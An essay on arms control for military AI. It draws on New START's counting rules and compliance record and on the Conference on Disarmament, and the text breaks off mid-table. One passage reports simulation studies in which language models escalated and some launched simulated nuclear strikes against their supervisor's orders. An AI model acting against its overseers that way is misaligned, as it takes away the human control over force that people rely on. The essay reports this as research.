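# Arms control for military AI: what New START and the Conference on Disarmament can teach

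## What arms control is for

Arms control is agreement between potential enemies to limit the number, type, deployment or use of weapons. The term became common around 1960. Talks on abolishing weapons had failed for more than a decade, and strategists in the United States and Britain began to ask what two nuclear powers could usefully agree on while they remained hostile. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, then limited their long-range nuclear forces through a series of agreements that began in 1972 and ended in February 2026. Armed forces are now building artificial intelligence into weapons, target selection and command systems, and some researchers propose applying arms control to these uses. Whether it would work depends on what arms control involves and why it worked where it did.

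The usual statement of arms control's purpose comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. Larsen and Wirtz's *Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (2009) lists their three aims: to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it comes, and to cut the political and economic cost of preparing for it. Having fewer weapons is not one of the aims, and Schelling wrote in *The Future of Arms Control* (1961) that it was not even clear that the level of armament would fall.

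Enemies can have a common interest in military matters. Suppose that each side could destroy most of the other's missiles by firing first. Neither wants a war, but in a crisis each knows that the other has the same reason to hurry, and a government that believes war is coming anyway does better to strike than to wait. Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack", and the political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, takes it to be the central idea of early arms control theory. If each side gives up some of its ability to strike first on condition that the other does too, both are safer. Schelling's *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), a reprint of a 1960 essay, adds that both sides also have an interest in avoiding false alarms, staying out of wars that a third party might provoke, and not paying for forces that merely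 cancel each other out. None of this requires trust, and Schelling thought that open distrust might even help, because two governments that pretend to trust each other will find it harder to see clearly what they have in common.

The three aims can conflict. Missiles that can hit cities but not other missiles give neither side a reason to fire first, so on this reasoning they make war less likely, but they also make any war more horrible. Forces that can survive a surprise attack may also be expensive, and Schelling warned that arms control could cost more than it saved. According to Larsen and Wirtz, most analysts put preventing war first. Anyone who claims that arms control "worked" therefore has to specify which of these aims it achieved.

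The agreement need not be a treaty. When Schelling wrote in 1960, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had for some time refrained from testing nuclear weapons, without a signed document or inspections. He counted this as arms control, since each side presumably held back because it expected the other to resume testing if it did. Arms control does require some mutual restraint, though. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives as a prominent example of military AI arms control a scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance in AI. That is deterrence by threat of sabotage, and it would become arms control only if the rivals also agreed, at least tacitly, on what each would refrain from building or attacking.

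### Near relations

Disarmament is the reduction or abolition of a class of weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, requires its members to give up biological weapons altogether. Arms control may or may not aim at disarmament, and it could even allow more of some weapon if the increase made a crisis less dangerous. Many campaigners for disarmament saw this difference at once and, Larsen and Wirtz report, regarded Schelling and Halperin as traitors to the cause.

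Non-proliferation aims to stop weapons from spreading to states that lack them, whereas arms control usually restricts existing arsenals, according to teaching material from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. The standard example of non-proliferation is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept international safeguards on their nuclear activities. The categories overlap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, notes in its summary that the treaty also commits the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament.

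Export control governs who may ship which weapons to whom. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2014 sets common standards for the import, export and transfer of conventional arms, but a state can comply fully while building up its own stockpile. The law of war governs how people fight, whatever weapons they use. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) forbids attacks aimed at civilians, whether with a rifle or a missile.

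The distinction between limits on procurement and rules on use also matters a good deal for AI arms control. Procurement limits cover what states buy, build and keep ready, while use rules restrict when or how a state may use a weapon it is free to own. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas in war but not its stockpiling, which the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibited as well. A forbidden stockpile exists before any war starts, so inspectors may find it, but a government can break a use rule in minutes, and its rivals may have no warning.

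A rule on the use of military AI already exists in outline. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed not to use AI in nuclear command and control, according to Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026). This wording is the think tank's paraphrase, and it is broad. A promise to keep a human in charge of the decision to launch would be much narrower than a promise to keep AI out of all nuclear command and control.

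### A treaty and a forum

New START was a treaty between the United States and Russia that capped their long-range nuclear forces and let each side inspect the other's bases. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed it in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. The U.S. Department of Defense gave its official purpose as increasing stability "at significantly lower levels" of delivery systems and warheads, so the treaty combined arms control with some disarmament. In 2021 they extended it for five years, the only extension its text allowed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, but in September 2025 it offered to keep observing the numerical caps for a year after the treaty ended. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Guterres (2026), in *Statement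 by the Secretary-General*, observed that for the first time in more than half a century no binding limits applied to the two largest nuclear arsenals.

The Conference on Disarmament is a standing body of 65 states that meets in Geneva. It took its present form in 1979, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Conference on Disarmament (CD)*, a year after a special session of the UN General Assembly recognised it as the world's single multilateral forum for negotiating disarmament. The Conference and its predecessors, which go back to 1960, produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, among other agreements listed by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. It works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. In March 2022 its members acknowledged a "longstanding impasse" over starting negotiations, in a decision reprinted in the James Martin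 Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). None of the eight items in the Conference's *Agenda for the 2026 session* (2026) mentions AI. The closest item covers new types of weapons of mass destruction, and a targeting program would not easily fit that category.

New START and the Conference on Disarmament offer different kinds of lessons. New START was a finished treaty, so one can ask whether its limits made sense, whether each side could check them and whether both sides kept to them. The Conference is a forum for negotiating treaties, where the question is whether many states with unequal forces can agree on a text. Success in one does not imply success in the other. The United States and Russia negotiated New START directly with each other, outside the Conference, from April 2009 to April 2010, and needed no other state's consent.

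### Four kinds of military AI

Fujimoto and Benz define military AI as any system that a state's armed forces develop, operate or use, which includes software for ordering spare parts. Four narrower kinds are more directly related to the use of force.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone qualifies if its operator sends it towards a stretch of road and it picks out and hits a vehicle there unaided, but not if a pilot steers it by video until the moment of impact. In a 2024 position paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues listed examples in the air, on land and at sea, and Fujimoto and Benz wrote in 2026 that the number was still rising.

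AI that recommends targets narrows the options, then leaves the decision to a person. Fujimoto and Benz cite software from defence contractors such as Anduril and Palantir that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, to soldiers. The human decision distinguishes such software from an autonomous weapon in principle, but the difference may be small in practice if the person has only a few seconds to decide and no information besides the software's output.

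A third use is in nuclear command and warning, which comprises the sensors, computers and communication links through which a state detects an attack and orders a response. The Pentagon's strategy for connecting its forces, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, relies on AI to take in and analyse information so that commanders can decide faster. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. The work was still under way in 2025, when the US Government Accountability Office recommended a framework for measuring the progress of the version that includes allies. The strategy is evidence that the Pentagon plans to connect AI-assisted command to the nuclear system, but not that AI has any part in a decision to launch.

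Finally, a state could use general-purpose models, the large systems behind commercial chatbots, for cyberattacks or weapons design, although they were not built for war. Defence contractors have already partnered with leading AI companies to develop military applications of such models. How the models would behave in military roles is much less clear, and most of the evidence Fujimoto and Benz offer comes from simulations. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models play the leaders of rival nations, with cyberattacks and nuclear strikes among the available moves, and all five tended to escalate. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve newer models and found that some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. All of these models have since been replaced, and a role-play with no real weapons is weak evidence about what an army would let a model do. The studies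 do show that a user can put a model with no military training to military work with little more than a written instruction, which makes such models hard to distinguish from civilian products.

### The argument for transfer

The case for carrying arms control over from nuclear weapons to military AI can be set out in three premises and a conclusion.

Premise 1: Arms control reduced violence, chiefly by making nuclear war less likely.

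Arms control did this by limiting something that states could count, providing a way to check the count, establishing a procedure for reaching agreement, setting rules on use, and giving each state that mattered a reason to join and stay.

Premise 3: Military AI shares enough of these features, or states could give it enough of them, for the same method to work.

Conclusion: Agreed restraint on military AI would reduce violence too.

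People who favour arms control tend to take for granted that it helps prevent war. Fujimoto and Benz write that past agreements "demonstrably decreased" the likelihood and potential severity of conflict, and Guterres said when New START expired that nuclear arms control had helped to prevent catastrophe. Jervis, more cautiously, argues that a theory of arms control must rest on a theory of what causes war. Limits and reassurance should help if wars grow out of mutual fear, as many have said of 1914, but a limit that weakens the defender may do harm if wars come from aggressors whom nobody deterred, as in 1939.

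Jervis also gives a reason to doubt that the features made arms control succeed. Writing as the Cold War ended, he attributed its sudden progress less to technical or intellectual ingenuity than to the changes Mikhail Gorbachev had made inside the Soviet Union. If he is right, counting and inspection were largely a result of better relations, and copying them for AI would achieve little between governments whose relations are getting worse. But Gorbachev's changes can hardly be the full explanation, because the first agreements date from 1972, when the Soviet Union was not liberalising.

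Fujimoto and Benz give three reasons for using nuclear weapons as the precedent for AI: the stakes are comparable, nuclear arms control offers the longest record of rivals building verifiable agreements, and AI researchers already know the basic ideas of deterrence. Only the record is evidence that the method would transfer to AI. High stakes make success more valuable but no more likely, and researchers' familiarity with deterrence only makes the precedent easier to explain. Fujimoto and Benz think arms control in its current state is unprepared for AI, and they want AI researchers to help build what is missing.

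In 2023, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified three ways in which controlling AI would differ from controlling nuclear weapons. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led that of the bomb. AI is digital and does not need the heavy industry that warheads do, though this is truer of copying a model than of training the largest ones. And AI changes so quickly that the technology may have moved on before negotiators finish. Schelling described a similar problem in 1960, complaining that by the time two governments had agreed which missiles to ban or where to put their radars, some new discovery was likely to show that their reasons had been wrong.

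## What New START limited

New START put limits on things that both governments could count. Its text, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), set three ceilings for each side, usually called the central limits:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers
- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not

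The treaty covered land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles, ballistic missiles on submarines, and bombers equipped for nuclear weapons. A launcher is the silo, heavy truck or submarine tube that a missile is fired from, and it counts as deployed only when it holds a missile. Each side had seven years from the treaty's entry into force to meet all three limits, and both did so by the deadline of 5 February 2018. Each could choose its own mix of weapons within those limits.

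The limits of 1,550 and 700 restricted what a country had ready to use. The 800 limit guarded against breakout, a rapid move from compliance to a militarily useful excess. A country with 700 loaded launchers, 400 empty silos and a warehouse of spare missiles would satisfy the 700 limit, but could exceed it as fast as its crews could lower missiles into silos. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) explains that the ceiling on all launchers stopped either side from keeping a large reserve of this kind. The treaty did not limit missiles in storage. According to the Arms Control Association, these mattered less once spare launchers were scarce, and the two sides also banned systems designed for rapid reloading.

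### How the treaty counted

Two governments that agree on a limit must also agree on counting rules, which set how many units each weapon counts as. Under New START, each deployed missile and each deployed bomber counted as one delivery system. A missile's warhead count was the number of re-entry vehicles actually mounted on it. A re-entry vehicle is the shell that protects a single warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. A bomber counted as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry.

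The treaty also set when a new weapon began to count. A missile counted when it first left the factory, and a silo when workers first installed and closed its door. A submarine's tubes counted once the boat entered the water, and a bomber once its airframe came out of the assembly building. These were all physical events, which left little room to argue that a weapon was not yet finished.

A country with 400 land-based missiles carrying one warhead each, 240 submarine missiles carrying four each, and 60 bombers would have 400 + 240 + 60 = 700 delivery systems, which is the limit. The treaty counts each bomber as one warhead, so the country's warhead count would be (400 × 1) + (240 × 4) + (60 × 1) = 1,420, which is 130 below the limit. But if each bomber can carry 16 weapons, the 60 bombers could carry 960, and the country could deliver 2,320 warheads while still complying with the treaty.

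The example is close to the real American force. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2020) put the bomber force at 56 warheads under the treaty's rules and 1,180 with the bombers fully loaded.

The Congressional Budget Office describes the rule, which was off by a factor of twenty, as a compromise between two facts: bombers can carry nuclear weapons, but neither country keeps them loaded from day to day. The United States took its bombers off alert in 1992 and put their weapons in storage. Counting the weapons on the aircraft would have given zero, while counting what the aircraft could carry would have added hundreds of stored weapons to each side's total. The rule also makes sense if the main aim is to remove the temptation to strike first. A bomber needs hours to reach its target and its crew can turn back, so it is a poor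 weapon for a surprise attack on the other side's missiles.

The rule favoured bombers, though. If the country in the example replaced 40 of its submarine missiles with 40 bombers, it would still have 700 delivery systems. Its counted warheads would fall by 120, but the number it could deliver would rise by 480. In 2020 the United States did plan to expand its fleet of nuclear-capable bombers from 63 to 143, although the Air Force also wants bombers for conventional missions.

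Earlier treaties counted warheads differently. START I, signed in 1991, counted each missile as carrying the largest number of warheads ever tested on that type. The Congressional Budget Office applied the rules of four agreements to the same American force and counted 1,467 warheads under New START, 1,962 under the Moscow Treaty of 2002, 2,760 under START II, which never entered into force, and 3,920 under START I.

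New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, which made compliance easier. A country could remove some warheads, store them and keep the missile, whereas START I's rule would have pushed it to destroy the missile. But the country could also put the warheads back, which is known as uploading.

### What each side changed

The United States started above all three limits. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the country reduced its deployed delivery systems in three ways. The Navy disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines. The Air Force removed 50 Minuteman III missiles from their silos, and it converted about 30 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons.

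These steps affected the totals differently. An emptied silo no longer counted towards the 700, but it was still a launcher and so still counted towards the 800. The Air Force chose to keep all 50 empty silos in working order, so the United States had to make cuts elsewhere to meet the limit of 800. A disabled tube or a converted bomber dropped out of both totals. The 450 silos and 280 working tubes made up 730 of the 800 allowed, which left 70 for bombers and everything else.

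A converted weapon no longer counted toward the treaty's limits, so each side had an interest in how thorough the other's conversions were. The treaty required a conventional bomber to be distinguishable from a nuclear one of the same type, and barred the two from sharing an air base unless both governments agreed. The defence news site The War Zone reports that Russian officials complained about how little the US Navy had altered its submarine tubes.

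Russia had less to change because it was well under the limit on deployed delivery systems from the start. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*, it was also replacing many older weapons with new ones. To get under the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, it could put fewer warheads on its missiles, and outside analysts believe it did so with several types.

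The two governments exchanged data every six months and could publish the totals. The table begins with the first declaration, as printed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*. The figures for the next three dates come from the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011) and its January 2015 and December 2020 editions. The last row of declarations dates from the final exchange before Russia suspended its participation.

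| Date | US warheads | US deployed systems | Russian warheads | Russian deployed systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 1,800 | 882 | 1,537 | 521 |
| September 2011 | 1,790 | 822 | 1,566 | 516 |
| September 2014 | 1,642 | 794 | 1,643 | 528 |
| September 2020 | 1,457 | 675 | 1,447 | 510 |
| March 2022 | 1,515 | 686 | 1,474 | 526 |
| September 2022 | 1,420 | 659 | 1,549 | 540 |
| Limit from February 2018 | 1,550 | 700 | 1,550 | 700 |

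Over the same period, the American total of launchers and bombers, deployed or not, fell from 1,124 to exactly 800, and the Russian total fell from 865 to 759. Some of the American cut came from weapons that the Air Force had retired years before but that the treaty still listed as existing, such as the Peacekeeper missile and the B-52G bomber.

### What the treaty left free

Article V allowed each side to modernise and replace its weapons, and both did. The United States is replacing its missile submarines, its land-based missiles and its B-2 bombers, and plans to keep its B-52s flying with new engines. In the Senate, modernisation became almost a condition of ratification. Liang and Kimball recount that a bloc of senators led by Jon Kyl demanded a long-term plan and budget for it, and that Kyl voted against the treaty even after the Obama administration supplied new funding estimates.

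New START did not count warheads in storage. The Russian site topwar.ru's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год* (2026) summarises a survey of American forces that Hans Kristensen and colleagues published that year in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They estimated that the United States had about 3,700 usable warheads in February 2026, with about 1,370 on missiles, 300 at bomber bases, 100 at air bases in Europe and 1,930 in storage. More than half of the arsenal was therefore outside the treaty's limits, even though the United States was fully in compliance.

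*The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, estimates how many stored warheads the United States and Russia could return to their deployed forces. The United States could raise its land-based force from 400 warheads to at most 800 by putting three on about half of the missiles and refilling the 50 empty silos, though the refilling would probably take several years. Its submarines could in theory take 800 to 900 more. A more realistic figure is 400 to 500, because a submarine whose missiles are all full cannot make a small strike. Loading them would take many months as each boat came into port. Bombers would be quickest to load. Up to 800 weapons are available for them, and crews could load the hundreds stored at the bases within days or weeks. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines, and hundreds to its bombers. If both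 countries loaded everything they could, both deployed arsenals might nearly double.

The treaty also did not limit short-range nuclear weapons. In 2020 the Congressional Budget Office cited estimates of about 1,800 such warheads for Russia and 230 for the United States. In a speech to the Conference on Disarmament the day after the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, called this gap its most glaring shortfall. In the published text, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026) argues that the treaty covered almost all deployed American weapons but only a fraction of Russia's stockpile. The gap in short-range weapons is real, but the comparison is uneven because it counts Russia's whole stockpile while leaving out the 1,930 American warheads in storage.

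DiNanno also complained about two new Russian weapons, a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Skyfall and a nuclear torpedo called Poseidon. Neither is a ballistic missile or a bomber, so neither counted toward the treaty's limits. The treaty's only provision for such cases allowed a party that saw a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" emerging to raise it in a joint commission. The other party had to discuss the weapon but did not have to limit it.

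New START also left missile defences almost entirely unrestricted. The two sides acknowledged in the preamble that defences affect the value of offensive missiles, but the treaty only barred them from putting interceptors in launchers built for ballistic missiles, or ballistic missiles in launchers built for interceptors.

### Did the limits bind?

A limit binds if a country would have had more weapons without it. There is a serious argument that New START did not bind and only recorded what both governments already planned. Kristensen, in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, pointed out in 2011 that the first count already had Russia below 1,550 warheads and the United States close behind, seven years before the deadline. *The “New START” Agreement*, on the website New Paradigms Forum, disputed the claim that the treaty cut warheads by a third. That claim compared 1,550 with 2,200, the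 top of the Moscow Treaty's range. The cut was only 150 warheads, or less than nine per cent, from the bottom of the range, 1,700. And because New START counted each bomber as one warhead, it might not force either side to remove any warheads from service.

According to the Congressional Budget Office, the American force that counted as 1,467 warheads under New START would have counted as 1,962 under the Moscow Treaty, which was within the older treaty's range. Some of the advertised reduction therefore came from a change in counting rules. New START would also have allowed three warheads on each land-based missile, but the Pentagon chose in its 2010 review of nuclear policy to deploy only one, because it reasoned that a silo with several warheads is a more tempting target.

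But the declarations in the table all use the same counting rules, and the American count fell by 343 warheads and 207 deployed delivery systems between 2011 and 2020. The limit on delivery systems clearly constrained the United States, since the Navy gave up working launch tubes that it had missiles to fill.

Russia never had more than 540 deployed delivery systems in these declarations, so the limit of 700 cannot have constrained it. The limit of 1,550 warheads probably did, since a government with no use for more warheads would be unlikely to stay as close to the limit as Russia did. Russia began just under the limit, rose to 1,643 warheads in 2014 and was back under by the deadline. The rise may only reflect new missiles arriving before old ones were removed. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 warheads. The State Department later judged, according to Liang and Kimball, that Russia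 was probably close to the limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it slightly for part of that year. The evidence after 2022 is weaker because it rests on American estimates made without inspections.

A limit can also restrict a country's forces without making much military difference. In 2012 the Pentagon concluded that Russia could not gain a significant advantage through any plausible expansion of its nuclear forces, even if it cheated or abandoned the limits, because enough American submarines would survive at sea to retaliate. That ability to retaliate made the treaty safer to sign, but it also suggests that a somewhat larger Russian force would have changed little.

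### What more weapons would have cost

One of Schelling and Halperin's aims for arms control was to make preparing for war cheaper. Before New START was extended in 2021, Congress asked the Congressional Budget Office how much it would cost to expand American forces to the levels of three earlier agreements. The office counted warheads by the Moscow Treaty's rules and gave its estimates in 2020 dollars.

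| Warheads | Method | One-time cost | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700–2,200 | No change to existing plans | None | None |
| 3,000–3,500 | Upload existing missiles | $0.1 billion | None |
| 3,000–3,500 | Buy more missiles, submarines and bombers | $114–172 billion | $3–8 billion |
| 6,000 | Upload, and buy some more | $88–149 billion | $4–10 billion |
| 6,000 | Mainly buy more | $410–439 billion | $24–28 billion |

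For comparison, the office estimated that producing the replacements already planned would cost $240 billion. Its estimates leave out new warheads, which it priced very roughly at $15 million to $20 million each, as well as any new bases and factories.

Nobody had proposed to build the force in the bottom row, and the office priced it because Congress asked, so its cost is not money that New START saved. The second row shows that the United States could have gone well beyond the treaty's limits for about $100 million, using warheads it already had. Cost therefore did not keep it at 1,550. The explanation must be the treaty, a judgement that more warheads were not worth having, or both. Critics and supporters of extension agreed that Russia could probably upload warheads faster, at least at first. The critics blamed New START's rule of counting only mounted warheads, while supporters thought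 the Russian advantage was a reason to keep the limit in force.

### Since February 2026

The treaty's expiry is a test of the two readings. If the limits held forces down, forces should start to rise. If the limits only recorded existing plans, little should change.

The American government has prepared to expand its deployed nuclear forces, and may have begun. DiNanno told the Conference that the United States had stored capacity it could use "if directed by the President". The Air Force command in charge of missiles and bombers announced that, if ordered, it could put more warheads on Minuteman III missiles and restore the nuclear role of every B-52. Thirty of the 76 B-52s carry only conventional weapons. Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico* describes the changes needed to convert them back as fairly modest, involving wiring, connection boxes and switches for the nuclear codes.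 Adding warheads to the missiles would be harder, because some would first need a new payload bus, the stage that releases several warheads towards different targets.

On 3 March the Air Force launched a Minuteman III with more than one unarmed re-entry vehicle, Defense Daily reported in *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*. The launch was a test, not a deployment, and crews had already practised returning a Minuteman to three warheads in July 2020, while the treaty was in force, so it is poor evidence of a change in policy.

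The clearest sign that the limit constrained the United States is a law of July 2025 that provided $62 million towards reopening the disabled submarine tubes. Work could start only after 1 March 2026, when the treaty would have expired. Congress would have had no reason to fund this work if the limit had not kept the tubes closed. Four tubes on each of 14 submarines make 56, as many as on three and a half of the new Columbia-class submarines, which cost about $8.5 billion each with their missiles. At the current average of just over four warheads a missile, 56 missiles would carry about 235 warheads. But the Federation of American Scientists expects the reopening to take months or even years and to face considerable opposition inside the government.

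Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported on 10 February that the Navy had already begun putting more missiles on some submarines. This is hard to reconcile with either the date in the law or the Federation's estimate, and Semafor may have been describing the start of preparations.

Longer-term plans have changed less. In April, Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe, who runs the Navy's submarine missile programmes, told Congress that at least 12 Columbia-class submarines would replace the 14 Ohios. The new boats have 16 missile tubes each, so 12 would carry 192, compared with 280 today. Wolfe also stated in *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* (2026) that the Navy's next warhead would not increase the deployed stockpile. This continuity is only weak evidence that the treaty followed the plans. The Federation of American Scientists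 argues that both countries built their modernisation programmes on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's levels, and two months is too short a time to redesign a submarine fleet. Money is also an obstacle to expansion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) predicts only a modest upload. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, suggested in an interview for the article that the Pentagon would not want to do anything that competed with replacing its ageing weapons.

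Russia has said it will stay within the old limit on deployed warheads, according to Il Giornale. It has no urgent reason to do otherwise, since it can add warheads to its missiles later if the United States does so first. But it is hard to verify that Russia is keeping its word. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* notes that even in the treaty's last three years, American officials detected no breakout but could not confirm that Russia was under the warhead limit, because inspections had stopped.

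## What a limit on military AI could count

New START could cap missiles because a missile is large and expensive, takes a long time to build and belongs to a government. Nothing in military AI has all of these properties. A limit could still count at least five things, though each choice would leave some military uses of AI unrestricted. In the table, a platform is the vehicle, aircraft or vessel that carries a weapon, and a training run is the long computation that produces an AI model.

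| What to count | One unit | Who holds it | Copying and hiding | What the limit would restrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon platforms | A drone, or an uncrewed vehicle or ship | Armed forces | Needs a factory; small ones are easy to hide | Autonomous weapons |
| Autonomous function | A weapon whose software can select and attack targets | Armed forces and contractors | Copies in minutes; invisible from outside | Autonomous weapons |
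| AI chips | A chip above a set performance | Mostly companies with data centres | Very hard to make; hard to hide in thousands | General-purpose models and software built on them |
| Large training runs | A run above a set amount of computation | A few AI companies | Hard to hide, but the resulting model is easy to copy | General-purpose models and software built on them |
| Deployed models | A model in military service | Armed forces, companies, anyone with a copy | Copies like any other file | Target recommendation, nuclear command, cyberattack |

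### Weapon platforms

Drones are the closest thing to missiles on this list, since an inspector can see and touch them, but there are far more of them to count. New START allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In July 2026 President Zelensky claimed that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Independent analysts put the figure much lower, at about 4 million in 2025 and 5 to 6 million in 2026 (TechRadar, *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial*). Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian serviceman and former member of parliament, put planned 2026 production of "first-person view" drones alone, which a pilot steers by video, at 8 to 9 million (UA.News, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, 2026).

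The estimates for one country in one year therefore differ by at least four million. If Ukraine had agreed to make no more than seven million, a rival could not tell from these figures whether Ukraine was complying. TechRadar reports that Russia makes 1.2 to 1.8 million a year, but that estimate comes from Ukrainian intelligence.

The problem is somewhat smaller than production figures suggest, because New START limited stocks, and many attack drones explode on their first flight. The stock at any moment is therefore much smaller than a year's production. But a treaty would also have to describe the weapons it counts, and these change quickly. In the first eight months of 2026, the Ukrainian defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment, or about six a day, according to UA.News. Not all of them were drones, but a list of types like the one in New START would be out of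 date within weeks.

Spending is a worse measure than the number of weapons. Ukraine asked its partners for $60 billion in military support and investment in 2026, partly to keep its lead over Russia in drones. A sum like that also covers airframes, explosives and much else, so it doesn't show how much a state spends on AI.

A platform limit would be more practical for large systems such as uncrewed warships and combat aircraft, which are expensive and few. It would leave out the small drones now used for much of the fighting in Ukraine. It would also have no effect on software that recommends targets to a soldier or on AI in a nuclear command centre, because neither needs a platform of its own.

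### The autonomous function

A treaty could limit drones that select and attack targets by themselves and allow any number of others. Governments still disagree about which weapons fit that description, but even if they agreed, the limit would have a serious weakness.

Suppose a treaty allows each side 1,000 autonomous drones. One state has none, but it owns 10,000 remotely piloted drones, each with a camera and a processor good enough to recognise targets. Its engineers have written an update that lets the drones attack without a pilot. If 200 technicians install it by cable, at ten minutes a drone, the state will have ten times the permitted number after 10,000 × 10 ÷ 200 = 500 minutes, a little over eight hours. If the drones can receive updates by radio, the conversion will take even less time.

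Adding warheads to bombers or submarines takes far longer than updating a drone's software. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that it would take days or weeks for American bombers and many months for submarines. Crews would also have to move the warheads out of guarded storage, which satellites might detect. A software update doesn't change how a drone looks, and the state can restore the old software before an inspector arrives.

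But the eight hours cover only the last step. A sensible army would first spend months developing the software and testing it on some of its drones, since an unreliable update could ruin the entire fleet or kill its own soldiers. The drones also need suitable hardware. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024), a study of how far outsiders can tell civilian from military AI, notes that a drone's size and weight limit the computing power it can carry. If the 10,000 drones had no suitable processor, the state would have to buy one for each drone and install it, which might take months and would leave purchase records.

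The choice of counting rule therefore matters as much as it did for warheads. A rule like New START's would count only the drones that have autonomous software installed. A rule like START I's, which went by what a state had tested, would count every drone of a type once one of them had been tested in autonomous mode. The state in the example would then be 9,000 over the limit before it updated any of the others. This rule would remove most of the advantage of a sudden update, but it would also count thousands of drones that soldiers steer by hand. Either the ceiling would have to be very high, or states would have to give up cheap weapons that they consider ordinary, which a state at war is unlikely to accept.

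### Chips, training runs and models

The other things a limit could count involve how companies make and run AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines rules for projects that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, and deliberately excludes smaller projects. Such rules would affect the companies that train general-purpose models, and so could restrain AI for cyberattacks and weapons design, as well as any targeting software that contractors build on those models.

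A state could obey a strict limit on advanced chips and still field any number of autonomous drones. Hickey points out that durability, security and reliability often matter more than speed for equipment in the field, and he expects military systems to keep using older types of chip. When he wrote, the AI in most weapons also needed much less computing power than the models behind chatbots.

A cap on training runs would limit the number of calculations that go into one model. It would be more precise than a cap on chips, because a company could still own any number of chips for weather forecasting or running existing models. But a military model need not come from a large run. Fine-tuning, in which engineers train a finished model further on a small set of specialised data, takes far fewer calculations than the original training. Hickey gives the example of a model that learns general object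 recognition in its first training and can pick out an adversary's missile movements after fine-tuning on satellite and sensor data. The large run would look civilian, and the fine-tuning would be too small to count. Better algorithms would also weaken the cap by getting more capability from the same number of calculations. Baker and colleagues warn that even a rule that states can verify perfectly needs a separate analysis of whether it addresses the danger.

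Deployed models are closest to what a government would worry about, but they are the worst unit to count. A model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, fit into fairly small files. An army running a thousand copies of a targeting model is not necessarily more dangerous than one running a single copy on a larger computer, so the number of copies means little. Governments also don't know what a model can do in the way they know a missile's range. They have to test it, and a rival may have fine-tuned its version for tasks that no outsider has tested. For nuclear command, where there are few systems, states would do better to agree on where they may not use a model at all than on how many they may have.

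### Distinguishability and integration

Most of these difficulties fit a general account of why states manage to limit some technologies and not others, which the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe give in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They observe that nearly every military technology also has civilian uses, and argue that whether states can limit a technology depends on where it falls on two scales.

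Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one. It is high if the two versions look different, come from different production lines and sit in different places, and if converting one into the other takes a long time. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When distinguishability is low, a state needs more inspection to catch cheating. High integration makes inspection more dangerous, since an inspector checking one weapon may learn about many others, or about commercial secrets. Inspection good enough to detect cheating may also reveal what an enemy could exploit, and distinguishability and integration together determine how severe this transparency-security trade-off is.

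| Distinguishability | Integration | Expected result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Few obstacles | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
| Low | Low | Agreement with intrusive inspection | Nuclear technology |
| High | High | Agreement with little or restricted inspection | Warships, tanks |
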